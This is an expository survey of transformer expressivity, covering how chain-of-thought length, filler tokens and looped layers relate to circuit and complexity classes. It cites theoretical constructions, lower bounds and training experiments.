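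The number of possible chains is polynomial in the input length n, but it can still be enormous. For an input of a million tokens, a logarithmic chain might have 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ such chains, or about n¹⁷. No one could build a circuit that large. The theorem shows that transformers with logarithmic chains stay within TC0 as inputs grow, but it does not rule out that 20 tokens of reasoning are useful in practice.

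A chain of thought whose length grows linearly with the input does add computing power, under the usual assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. With n + 1 tokens of chain for an input of length n, a transformer can recognise every regular language, so it can simulate any finite-state machine on any text. For example, it can simulate the shuffle chain by treating the 120 rows as states. At each step, the network reads the previous state from the last token, counts how many tokens it has written, uses the hash to fetch the input symbol with that number, and looks up the next state.

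Context-free languages are those with nested structure, such as correctly bracketed formulas and most of the syntax of programming languages. Because of the quadratic time limit, transformers with linear chains can recognise all of these languages only if some method does so in roughly quadratic time. The fastest known general method takes as long as multiplying two n × n matrices, and nobody knows how to do that in roughly quadratic time.

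A chain of thought of about n² tokens is enough to solve the path problem. The standard method, depth-first search, follows edges until it reaches a dead end or a node it has already seen, then backs up to the last node with an untried exit. Starting from 1 with the edges 3→8, 1→3 and 8→5, it visits 1, 3, 8 and 5, then stops. A computer that can jump to any memory cell needs only linear time, but a Turing machine must wind its tape back and forth and takes about n² steps. Attention can also reach any position directly, so Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that a transformer needs fewer than n² tokens.

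If the chain may have any polynomial length, the upper and lower bounds meet, and transformers with a chain of thought solve exactly the problems in P. With n³ tokens, for example, they can solve everything in TIME(n³) and nothing beyond roughly TIME(n⁶), and both classes are in P. The solvable problems include Horn satisfiability and circuit evaluation, which are among the hardest in P, but exclude any search that takes more than polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this result as the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. A chain of polynomial length can still be very long. For a question of 1,000 tokens, n² is a million tokens of reasoning and n³ is a billion.

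With no limit on the length of its chain of thought, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine for as long as the machine runs. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that this takes a slightly different setup, in which the model stops when it writes a special token, because the length of the chain can't be fixed in advance.

### Evaluating a circuit gate by gate

Li and colleagues reached a similar result using circuits instead of Turing machines. Their transformer writes the output of one gate at each step. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, gate 3 computes NOT of input 1, and gate 4 computes AND of gate 3 and input 2. If the inputs are 0 and 1, gates 3 and 4 both output 1, so the chain is two tokens, 1 and 1, and the second is the answer.

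The position embeddings, the part of each vector that depends only on its place in the text, store the circuit's wiring. Each one gives the type of the next gate and the numbers of the two gates or inputs that feed it. Attention fetches their two values, the feedforward stage combines them, and the network writes the result as a token. Later steps read that token at the first layer, no matter how deep the gate was in the circuit, so T tokens are enough for any circuit with T gates. The numbers in the network need only a constant number of bits, and the vectors need about log n entries, which is enough to number the gates.

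The drawback is that the circuit is built into the network, so each input length needs its own network and the family of networks is not uniform. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation uses the same weights at every length.

Li and colleagues also show exactly how much computing power each token adds if the vectors may be much longer, with a length polynomial in n, and the numbers have logarithmically many bits. With T tokens, a transformer then has the same power as a circuit with about T gates, each of which performs a whole TC0 computation. Every extra token adds one more such computation, which can use the results of all the earlier ones.

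### Arithmetic and linear equations

Lists of gate values and machine steps look nothing like the reasoning that language models write. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that ordinary mathematical working also does the job for two common tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. To avoid fractions and rounding, they calculate with remainders modulo a prime number, so that every number is one of a fixed set of tokens. Modulo 11, a chain might read:

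2 × (3 + 4) − 5 = 2 × 7 − 5 = 3 − 5 = 9

Each stage carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. For equations, each stage removes one variable from all equations but one, as in the elimination method taught in school.

Without written steps, a fixed-depth transformer with log precision and polynomial size cannot do either task at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. For arithmetic, the numbers 0 and 1 are enough to show why. With only these values, x × y is 1 exactly when both x and y are 1, which makes it an AND gate, and 1 − x is a NOT gate. Any logical formula can therefore be written as an arithmetic expression, and evaluating logical formulas is complete for NC1. The total amount of work is small, but it is hard to compress deeply nested operations into a fixed number of parallel stages.

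A small network can do arithmetic and solve equations if it writes out the steps. Feng and colleagues constructed one with five layers for arithmetic and one with four layers for equations. Both have five attention heads per layer and vectors whose length does not grow with the problem. They use standard softmax attention, which the construction needs only to copy from the one earlier position that meets some condition and to average over all positions that meet a condition.

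Copying is essential. Feng and colleagues also proved that constant-size recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep only a fixed-size memory of it, cannot solve these tasks in the same format, because they cannot store a long expression while they rewrite it. Copying also makes the chains long, since every stage repeats most of the previous one. An expression with 100 operations takes 100 stages, and the full chain's length grows roughly with the square of the expression's length.

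Another theorem covers dynamic programming, a family of methods that solve small subproblems first and combine their solutions to solve the full problem. One example is finding the fewest letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another. But the proof assumes that the network feeds whole vectors, rather than tokens, back into its first layer, so it describes a model that can pass more information from one step to the next than written text can carry.

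### How close the constructions come to real networks

Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation depends on three departures from standard transformers. The first is saturated attention, also called average hard attention. Without it, the lookup would blend the right cell with its neighbours. The second is strict masking, where each position attends only to earlier positions. Otherwise the search for the latest visit to cell 2 would always return the current position, which is also on cell 2. The third is projected pre-norm, a variant of layer normalisation that first selects part of the vector. Standard normalisation would rescale the pair that encodes the cell together with everything else in the vector, so the hash would no longer depend on the cell alone.

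Later papers replaced some of the assumptions, each with a tradeoff. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) that transformers with ordinary softmax attention and a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, but according to Brösamle and Eckstein, the chains are exponentially longer than the computation they simulate. An earlier construction kept both the number of weights and the number of bits constant, but it needed about s tokens for every machine step, where s is the memory the machine uses. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) builds on that construction and reduces the number of tokens per step to a small power of s.

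Brösamle and Eckstein keep softmax and low-precision numbers but let the network grow slowly with t, the number of machine steps. Their network stores positions in binary, and almost all the numbers inside it are −1, 0 or 1. It finds the latest visit to a cell by binary search, which takes more layers as the text grows. The table is based on their comparison of the constructions and ignores constant factors.

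| Construction | Layers | Vector length | Bits per number | Tokens for t machine steps | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | fixed | fixed | log t | t | average hard |
| Li and colleagues | fixed | log t | fixed | t log t | softmax |
| Jiang and colleagues | fixed | fixed | t | exponential in t | softmax |
| *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* | fixed | fixed | fixed | t × a small power of s | hard |
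| Brösamle and Eckstein | log t | log t | log log t | t | softmax |

None of these combines softmax attention, a network of fixed size and one token per machine step. The last row may be close enough in practice, because logarithms grow slowly. Brösamle and Eckstein applied their construction to a network the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 96-layer model from 2020. They calculated that in bfloat16 it could simulate a machine for at least about 8,000 steps, within a text of up to 65,536 tokens. The machine would have to be small, because with three tapes and ten symbols, about 49 states would fill the feedforward layers.

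### What trained networks learn

These proofs all use weights chosen by hand. To test what transformers learn through training, Li and colleagues trained small ones on four tasks, including the composition of five-object permutations. One group of networks learned to give the answer directly, and another learned to write a chain of thought first. For permutations, the chain listed the arrangement after each new permutation, as it did for the cups. A third group, trained with "hints", learned to output the intermediate results while reading the question but could not read them back. A chain gives a network both more to learn from and more steps to compute with, and the third group serves as a control that separates these two advantages.

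Without a chain, networks with two or more layers composed three permutations perfectly. At six permutations, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent, no better than guessing among five numbers, and even 12 layers didn't help. Only the networks with a chain learned the task well, as hints were not enough.

This matches the theory in outline, but the theory does not predict failure at six permutations. A dozen layers should be able to handle more than six by combining neighbouring permutations. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks on half of the five-object permutations, with one token for each permutation and the correct partial result as a label at every position. Their fitted line gives a limit of about 55 permutations for 12 layers. Li and colleagues used seven tokens for each permutation, which makes the task harder to learn. Their direct-answer networks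 also failed at parity, which is in TC0, and did no better than chance on inputs of 15 tokens or more. Failure to answer directly is therefore weak evidence of a limit on what a network can express. The comparison between tasks is better evidence, because hints were enough for adding numbers modulo a prime but not for permutations.

Feng and colleagues found a similar contrast on arithmetic, equations and two dynamic programming tasks. They trained each network on a million examples. Three-layer networks with a chain of thought reached almost perfect accuracy on all four tasks, even for systems of five equations, where the chain runs to about 500 tokens. Networks with three to five layers that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60 per cent, and did worse as the problems grew. With a chain of thought, accuracy on arithmetic was still above 95 per cent even when 30 per cent of the training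 examples lacked a step and contained a wrong token. Networks trained on expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18, which suggests that they had learned a method rather than just memorising examples.

Brösamle and Eckstein tested much longer chains. They trained transformers to imitate depth-first search on hard Sudokus, where the solver fills in cells and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. A six-layer network trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens often failed on puzzles that needed far fewer tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made no difference. The result fits their own construction, in which longer chains need more layers, better than constructions in which longer chains need more precision.

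They also tried a variant in which the network periodically writes a summary of the solver's current state and continues from the summary alone. An ordinary chain of thought only grows, so the text becomes as long as the computation, whereas a Turing machine can overwrite its tape. With summaries, the text's length depends on how much information the computation has to store, and a Sudoku solver has to store about as much for a hard puzzle as for an easy one. A 12-layer network was trained this way only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens to solve. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles in the test set, each of which takes between one and nine million tokens.

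In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the networks chains to imitate. The results show that training can teach a small transformer to carry out a long serial method one token at a time, but they don't show that the transformer would discover the method by itself.

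## How long does the chain of thought have to be?

With two cups instead of five, each shuffle either swaps the cups or leaves them alone. The cups end up where they started if the number of swaps is even, so the two-cup problem is parity. A model can solve it by writing the running parity after each bit. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means the number of 1s in the input is odd.

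Computing parity this way takes N tokens for N bits. If a much shorter chain would also work, a cap on the number of written steps would rule out less than it seems to. We can't tell from the circuit classes whether a shorter chain is enough, because parity is in TC0 and so might need no chain at all.

### Fixing bits until the answer is settled

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved that under unique hard attention, where each head reads a single position, any chain for parity must grow in proportion to N. This doesn't follow just from the fact that parity depends on every bit, because the position a head reads can depend on the whole input. For example, a transformer can check whether all bits are 1 without a chain, by using a single head to look for a 0 anywhere in the text.

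The proof builds on Hahn's method of fixing a small, randomly chosen share of the input bits. The fixed bits give the attention heads high-scoring positions, which draw attention away from most of the free bits. Some choice of fixed bits leaves, say, 90 per cent of the input free while making every vector the network computes from the question depend on at most c free bits, where c does not grow with N.

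The next stage fixes the chain's tokens one at a time. For each head at the position that writes the first token, we find the position it could read that can reach the highest score under some setting of the free bits. That position's vector depends on at most c free bits, so we set those bits to the values that produce this score. The head now reads this position whatever the other bits are. Repeating this for all H heads in all L layers fixes the first token and uses at most c × H × L bits. The second token depends on the question and the first token, which no longer varies, so the same procedure fixes it too.

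Making all T tokens in a chain constant therefore requires fixing at most c × H × L × T input bits. If T grows more slowly than N, most of the input is still free when every token, including the answer, has become constant. This can happen for the all-ones problem, where a single 0 settles the answer, but not for parity, where flipping any free bit changes the answer. A chain that computes parity must therefore have at least about N/(c × H × L) tokens.

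The theorem allows the network's vectors and vocabulary to grow with the input, so making them larger doesn't avoid the bound. The proof puts c into an exponent once per layer, so c is astronomically large for a deep network. The theorem therefore shows how the chain must grow as inputs get very long, but it gives no useful minimum length for a 100-layer model working on 1,000 bits.

For problems that a finite-state machine can solve, Amiri and colleagues found that a hard-attention transformer needs no chain if the problem is in AC0 and a chain that grows linearly with input length if it is not. The four-cup problem is in TC0 but, like the five-cup problem, still needs a linear chain.

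### Products, medians and paths

The same method gives bounds for three other problems, all close to the shortest chains known. The table ignores constant factors.

| Problem | Chain must have at least | Known chain |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N tokens | N tokens: running parities |
| Product of two N-bit numbers | N tokens, even for the middle bit alone | N log N tokens: a fast Fourier transform |
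| Median of N numbers | N tokens | N tokens: the smaller half of the numbers, in order |
| Path in a directed graph with E edges and V nodes | E tokens, up to a logarithmic factor | E log V tokens: breadth-first search |

The bound for finding paths comes from encoding parity as a graph. Each place in the bit string gets two nodes, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". A 0 adds edges from each node to the next node with the same label, and a 1 adds edges to the next node with the opposite label. A path leads from the first "even" node to the last one exactly when the number of 1s is even, so a short chain that finds paths would also solve parity. This bound holds only for hard attention, but it doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, unlike the claim that one forward pass cannot find paths.

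Amiri and colleagues also trained ordinary softmax transformers on these tasks. For parity, they shortened the chains by keeping only every kth running parity, so the model had to process k new bits for each token it wrote. Two-layer networks succeeded on inputs of up to 500 bits when k was at most about 3, so the chain could be cut to about a third of its length but still had to grow with the input.

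On graphs with more than five nodes, networks without a chain did no better than chance at finding paths, while networks that wrote out a breadth-first search were almost always right. In multiplication, networks without a chain failed mainly on the middle digits, which depend on the most input bits. With the Fourier chain, small networks multiplied 8- to 16-bit numbers with at least 99.8 per cent accuracy.

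### Why parity needs written steps in practice

Softmax transformers with layer normalisation can compute parity in one forward pass. David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed one that does in 2022, but could not get a transformer to learn this through training. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the difficulty to sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped on its own. The average sensitivity over all strings of n bits is n for parity, about √n for majority, and 1 for "report the first bit".

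Flipping one bit of a long input barely changes a head's average, so the network must magnify the change to reverse its answer. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the spread of its entries, so a spread of 0.001 magnifies differences a thousandfold. Hahn and Rofin proved that if the weights stay bounded, the average squared magnification must grow at least as fast as the average sensitivity divided by √(n log n). This bound grows without limit for parity, where it is about √(n / log n), but not for majority or the first bit.

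Such magnification is fragile because it requires the entries of a vector to be almost equal. A slight change to the weights makes the entries less equal and removes most of the magnification. In a wide enough network that computes parity, even a tiny random change to the weights makes the average squared error on sufficiently long strings as large as if the network had output 0, halfway between its two possible answers of 1 and −1. Training would have to find the right weights almost exactly, and a network that is slightly off may work on short strings but fail on longer ones.

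Writing the running parity at each step removes the problem, because each new token depends on only two bits, the previous parity and the next input bit. Hahn and Rofin measured how strongly small changes to the weights affected trained networks. Without a chain of thought, the effect grew steadily as the input grew from 4 to 30 bits, but with one it stayed low even at about 300 bits. Their theorem covers encoders in the limit of long inputs, and it describes which solutions are fragile but does not model training.

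*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to randomly chosen weights. The settings that compute parity at every length take up zero volume in the space of all settings, so random initialisation almost surely misses them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same theorem covers "report the first bit", which transformers learn well at ordinary lengths. Training also moves the weights away from where they started, and the evidence for that stage is only experimental. In the experiments, the networks were still biased toward functions of low sensitivity after training.

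The network faces another obstacle when it must also discover which bits matter. The answer in Kim and Suzuki (2024), *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, is the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits. For 32 bits out of 64, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets, and the answers for any two agree on exactly half of all inputs. The gradient, which the training procedure uses to adjust the weights, is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct. Kim and Suzuki proved that small worst-case errors in the gradient can keep any method that takes only a polynomial number of training steps from detecting the difference.

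A one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update if the training examples include intermediate steps, each the parity of two earlier values. Only the correct pair of values predicts each step's result, so the gradient points clearly to that pair. In experiments with 64-bit inputs, a network trained only on final answers never did better than chance, while one given the correct earlier steps during training solved the task. A network that had to continue from its own steps failed as errors built up, unless a filter blocked steps that relied on uninformative earlier ones. For the proof, Kim and Suzuki simplified the network by building in a function that turns a sum of two bits into their parity.

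A chain may also help a network do well on inputs it has not seen. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derived an upper limit on the error for new inputs in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*. For parity, the limit grows linearly with the number of bits if the network writes a chain, and exponentially if it does not. They assume that training finds weights at least as small, and at least as robust to small changes, as those of a network they built by hand. Without a chain, the actual error may grow more slowly than the upper limit.

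### A different bottleneck

The lower bounds depend on which resource the model of a transformer limits. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) limits the flow of information instead of the number of positions a head can read. When producing the next token, the network may use only a fixed number of individual tokens from the text before any given point, plus a summary of that text in a fixed number of bits.

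Parity is easy in this model because one bit can summarise the earlier text. Majority is hard because the summary would have to contain a count, and solving it takes a chain that grows linearly. This reverses Hahn and Rofin's ranking, in which majority is the easier problem to learn. Finding a path is hard by either measure, and in this model the chain must grow in proportion to the number of edges.

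Tomlinson and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on majority, path-finding and a number-matching task, with problem sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning off, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to problem size. Small transformers can learn majority without a chain of thought, so the model's failure on that task without reasoning comes from its training. The model also wrote more than it needed to. With its hidden reasoning off and a limit of 200 words, it still solved the largest path problems almost perfectly, though 50 or 100 words were too few.

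Some problems that need a chain of thought can be solved with one shorter than the input. Suppose a table lists one successor for each of 1,000 entries, and the task is to start at the first entry and follow five links. The model can write one token per link, so five tokens are enough. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that if the number of links to follow grows with the input, however slowly, the task is too hard for a single step in their model, but the chain needs only as many tokens as there are links to follow.

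A chain also has to contain steps that depend on one another. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) starts from the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on a task. A trained transformer that runs a constant number of times is itself a shallow circuit, so it cannot exceed this ceiling. If a longer chain raises the transformer's accuracy above the ceiling, no shallow circuit could have produced that chain, even approximately. The chain's tokens must therefore build on one another over a number of steps that grows with the input, so a thousand tokens that the model could have computed independently would not be enough.

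### Why nobody has proved that problems like these need longer chains

All these bounds are linear or nearly linear. Horn satisfiability or a hard scheduling problem could plausibly need n² tokens or more, but proving this would also prove that the problem needs about n² steps on any Turing machine, because a chain of thought can carry out one Turing machine step per token. Amiri and colleagues point out that complexity theorists have struggled to prove such bounds even for NP-complete problems.

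A Turing machine can simulate a transformer, so a strong enough lower bound on the time needed to solve a problem would give a lower bound on the length of the chain. But Tomlinson and colleagues note that there are virtually no time bounds this strong for specific problems such as path-finding.

### More steps always solve more problems

One can still prove that problems with long minimum chains exist. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, showed that raising the budget of steps from r(n) to r(n)¹⁺ᵋ, for any ε above zero, always adds solvable problems. In symbols,

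CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)¹⁺ᵋ)

where CoT(r(n)) is again the set of problems that transformers can solve with chains of about r(n) tokens, and ⊊ means that the first set lies inside the second and is smaller. The budget r(n) must be at least n, must be something a Turing machine can compute efficiently, and must not make sudden jumps as n grows.

The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which states that Turing machines can solve more problems given sufficiently more time. The theorem's proof constructs a machine that simulates every faster machine and gives the opposite answer. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran used known simulations between transformers and Turing machines rather than repeating this construction, because it is unclear how one transformer would read a description of another and simulate it. A Turing machine can simulate a chain of n² tokens in at most about n⁶ steps.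 Turing machines can solve more problems in n¹⁸ steps than in n⁶, and a transformer with a chain of n¹⁸ tokens can solve anything they solve in n¹⁸ steps. Transformers can therefore solve more problems with n¹⁸ tokens than with n².

To narrow this enormous gap, suppose for the sake of contradiction that n² tokens could solve everything that n³ tokens can:

1. Take any problem that a transformer can solve with n⁴ tokens. Pad each input with meaningless stars until its length is N = n^(4/3). Since n⁴ = N³, a transformer can solve the padded problem with N³ tokens.
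2. By the assumption, N² tokens are then enough for the padded problem. In terms of the original length, that is n^(8/3).
3. A new transformer receives the original input without the stars, writes them itself, and then continues with the shorter chain. The total is about n^(8/3) tokens, which is less than n³.

So n³ tokens could solve everything that n⁴ can, and by the assumption n² tokens could too. Repeating the argument raises the exponent from 4 to 6, then 10, then 18. But n² tokens cannot solve everything that n¹⁸ can, so the assumption was false. The same reasoning works for any ε, with more repetitions when ε is small.

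Most of the paper is about carrying out these steps with attention. For example, the transformer for the padded problem ignores the stars by giving them extremely low attention scores. The argument works only if r(n) is at least n, because the new transformer must have enough tokens to write the stars. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran expect a similar result for shorter chains but have not proved it.

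A cap of n² written tokens therefore excludes some problem that n^2.01 tokens would solve, whatever the fixed number of layers and the weights. This holds even if TC0 turns out to equal P. However, the theorem is about how the budgets grow with input length, and at a length of 1,000 the larger budget is only 7 per cent bigger. The proof also doesn't identify a natural problem that the cap excludes, so it doesn't show that the cap rules out path-finding or any other familiar kind of search.

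The exclusion comes from a limit on total computation, since the proof is based on the number of steps a Turing machine needs to simulate the whole chain. The same method gives an unconditional limit on transformers that answer without a chain of thought. If the vectors have a fixed length, one forward pass takes roughly n² operations, so by the time hierarchy theorem it cannot solve every problem that a transformer can solve with a chain of n³ tokens. Proving that the lack of serial depth alone excludes a problem in P would still require showing that TC0 is smaller than P.

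## What do filler tokens, repeated layers and hidden-state feedback add?

A cap on written tokens limits only one way to give a model more computation for an answer. A developer can also add meaningless tokens to the question, run some layers several times, or feed the network's final vector back in as input instead of turning it into a token, and none of these methods produces steps a person could read.

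Meaningless tokens, also called padding, pause tokens or filler tokens, make the computation wider. If a 100-layer network reads a 50-token question followed by 300 dots, each layer updates 350 vectors instead of 50. The serial depth is still 100 layers, because the dots are there from the start, so the network can process them in parallel. Repeating a block of layers makes the computation deeper. Feeding a hidden-state vector back in as input also adds depth. Each time, it adds one full pass through the layers, as a written token would, but the vector can carry far more information.

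### One blank token for each combination

Suppose the question is whether any three edges in a list form a loop, such as 1→3, 3→8 and 8→1. A list of n edges has n³ ordered combinations of three. In their paper on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can check all such combinations at once if it has n³ blank tokens:

1. Each blank token works out its own combination from its position. With ten edges numbered 0 to 9, blank token 274 takes edges 2, 7 and 4. For other values of n, the network finds the digits in base n by division.
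2. Attention heads fetch the three edges from the question.
3. The feedforward stage checks whether each edge ends where the next one starts, and stores 1 for yes or 0 for no.
4. A final head averages these values over all the blank tokens. If even one combination forms a loop, the average is at least 1/n³, and the network answers yes.

The same method works for any logical formula with k variables that range over positions in the text. Each of the nᵏ blank tokens holds one assignment of the variables, and the network evaluates the formula from the inside out, with one layer for each level of nesting. For "for some c", the token for (a, b, c) averages the inner formula's truth values (0 or 1) over the n tokens that share its a and b, then checks whether the average is above 1/(2n). For "for most c", it checks whether the average is above one half.

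Logicians proved in 1990 that formulas with "for some", "for all" and "for most pairs" describe exactly the problems in TC0. A fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can therefore solve every problem in TC0, including any that an ordinary transformer can't. It can't solve problems outside TC0, because the padded text is still only polynomially long and a TC0 circuit can simulate the network as before. So padding doesn't let a transformer solve five-cup shuffles or directed paths at every length unless TC0 equals a larger class. The padding can also be very long. For a list of 1,000 edges, the loop check takes a billion blank tokens.

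*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) uses a more direct construction, with one blank token for each gate of a circuit and one for each wire. Two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. In the first, each wire token copies the value of the gate its wire comes from, and in the second, each gate token combines the values on its incoming wires. Padded transformers again match TC0 with log precision, and they match AC0 with constant precision.

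London and Kanade also proved two limits for constant-precision transformers that don't depend on any conjecture. First, a transformer without padding can't compute everything in AC0, even if its weights can be chosen separately for each input length, because circuits of some fixed polynomial size can simulate it and some problems in AC0 need larger circuits. Second, padding can't replace depth. For any number of layers, some deeper fixed-depth transformer solves problems that transformers with that many layers can't, even if they get any polynomial number of blank tokens.

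With enough padding, many details that affect ordinary transformers stop mattering. Svete and colleagues showed that the class of solvable problems is the same for softmax and average hard attention, for short and long vectors, and for logarithmic and higher precision. This requires only that each position's vector hold at least about log n bits in total, enough to tell the positions apart. Their softmax construction lets some settings, such as how sharply attention focuses, change with the length of the text. Depth still matters, as does whether the precision grows with the input. Svete and colleagues conjecture that no transformer of realistic size can cover all of TC0 without padding.

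### Filler in real language models

These theorems don't show whether a trained language model would use the extra width. Early evidence was mixed. London and Kanade cite one experiment in which replacing a model's chain of thought with dots lowered its performance, and another in which a model trained with up to 50 pause tokens did better at answering questions and at school mathematics. Language models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler tokens unless trained to use them.

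Newer models do gain from filler tokens and from repeats of the problem. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Ryan Greenblatt tested models on 907 mostly easy competition problems and told them to answer immediately, without reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent, and 51 per cent when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer. Rows of dots, 300 words of dummy Latin and stating the problem five times all worked about as well.

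Greenblatt also tested models on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. The table gives the percentage each model solved.

| Model | No filler | Counting to 100 | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
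| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |

The older GPT models gained nothing from filler tokens or from repeating the problem. Repetition was more reliable than filler, which made Gemini 3 Pro much worse. One likely reason is that each position in a decoder can draw only on the text up to that point, so the first words of a question can draw on the rest of it only in a second copy.

The extra tokens don't add serial depth, so the gains must come from more parallel work or from a better reading of the question. These gains are small compared with those from written reasoning. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 91 per cent of the competition problems. The difference fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because developers train models extensively to reason in writing and probably not to use filler. Greenblatt also notes that filler may help only with arithmetic, which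 is part of many of the competition problems too.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times before producing a token. Developers can build one from an existing language model. *Loop as a Bridge* (2026) describes a method that repeats the middle layers as a block and runs the early and late layers once each.

For the five-cup problem, each repetition can do one round of combining neighbouring shuffles, but doing this with the same weights every time is difficult for two reasons. The partial results to be combined are one position apart in the first round, two in the next, then four. Each layer also adds its output to what is already in the vector, so leftovers from one round can corrupt the next. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal use a small group of layers that divides whole numbers to work out where each position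 should look, and extra steps to erase old values. With about log n repetitions, a single set of weights can then simulate any finite-state machine on texts of any length n.

Looping also lets the network use the doubling method for paths. The network gets one blank token for every combination of start, midpoint and end, which is about a billion tokens for a graph with 1,024 nodes. In each round, it checks each combination at the corresponding blank token, then uses attention to collect the results for each pair of start and end.

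An ordinary transformer can do the same up to a fixed size by using separate layers for the rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to simulate a finite-state machine on 107 tokens or to find paths among 128 nodes, and 80 layers for 440,000 tokens or 2.1 billion nodes. But the construction for finding paths needs as many blank tokens as the cube of the number of nodes, which is about two million for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

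Finding paths in far fewer than log n rounds is probably impossible. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) connects transformers to a model of parallel computing in which many machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds. In that model, every known method for deciding whether a sparse graph is connected takes about log n rounds, and researchers widely conjecture that no method can do better.

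### From log n repetitions to all of parallel computing

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that padded transformers that repeat layers (log n)ᵈ times, where n is the input length, solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ. This is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits with majority gates can solve when their depth grows like (log n)ᵈ. For an input of about a million bits, log n is about 20 and (log n)² is about 400.

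One direction is simple. A circuit of constant depth can simulate each repetition, and stacking (log n)ᵈ of these circuits gives one of the right depth. The other direction uses complete problems in three stages:

1. Without looping, padded transformers can compute everything in TC0. This includes the simple translations that turn any problem in NL into a question about directed paths.
2. With log n repetitions they can also answer that question, so they can solve every problem in NL. Now they can perform more powerful translations as well, namely any that takes only logarithmic memory.
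3. Such a translation can turn any problem in TCᵈ into the task of evaluating a circuit of depth (log n)ᵈ. The network evaluates the circuit level by level, computing all the gates on a level at once, and so needs about one repetition per level.

The table shows what this means for padded transformers with log precision.

| Repetitions | Problems they can solve | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | TC0 | Counting, sorting, division |
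| log n | TC1 | Five-cup shuffles, directed paths, products of many matrices |
| (log n)ᵈ | TCᵈ | Evaluating circuits of depth (log n)ᵈ |
| Any fixed power of log n | NC | Everything with a fast parallel algorithm |
| Any polynomial | P | Horn satisfiability, evaluating any circuit |

Svete and colleagues found that with constant precision, the middle rows become ACᵈ, the same classes without majority gates. The loss is modest because an extra factor of log n in depth is enough to replace the majority gates. They also showed that separate layers give the same power as repeated ones, so looping saves weights without changing what the model can compute.

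The last row of the table follows from the same level-by-level method, since a circuit of polynomial size has at most polynomial depth. At that depth, looped transformers can solve every problem that a polynomial-length chain of thought can, including the long chains of if-then rules that probably have no fast parallel solution. Solving all of these problems requires serial depth that grows polynomially, whether or not the network writes out its steps.

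### Repetitions compared with written steps

When only a few steps are allowed, a looped transformer can compute more than a chain of thought. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare how the two evaluate a circuit. A chain of thought works gate by gate, so its length depends on the circuit's size. A looped transformer with enough space works level by level, so the number of repetitions depends on the circuit's depth. A circuit with a million gates arranged in 20 levels takes about a million written tokens or 20 repetitions.

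A chain of log n tokens doesn't take a transformer beyond TC0. A chain of (log n)ᵈ tokens consists of (log n)ᵈ⁻¹ stretches of that length, so it stays within TCᵈ⁻¹, while repeating layers (log n)ᵈ times reaches all of TCᵈ. If those two classes differ, as almost everyone believes, repeating layers solves more problems than a chain of thought with the same number of steps.

Xu and Sato trained both kinds of network and taught the chain-of-thought models to imitate the steps of a sequential algorithm. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

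| Task | 4 repetitions | 6 repetitions | 8 repetitions | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 shuffles | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Directed paths, 32 nodes | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
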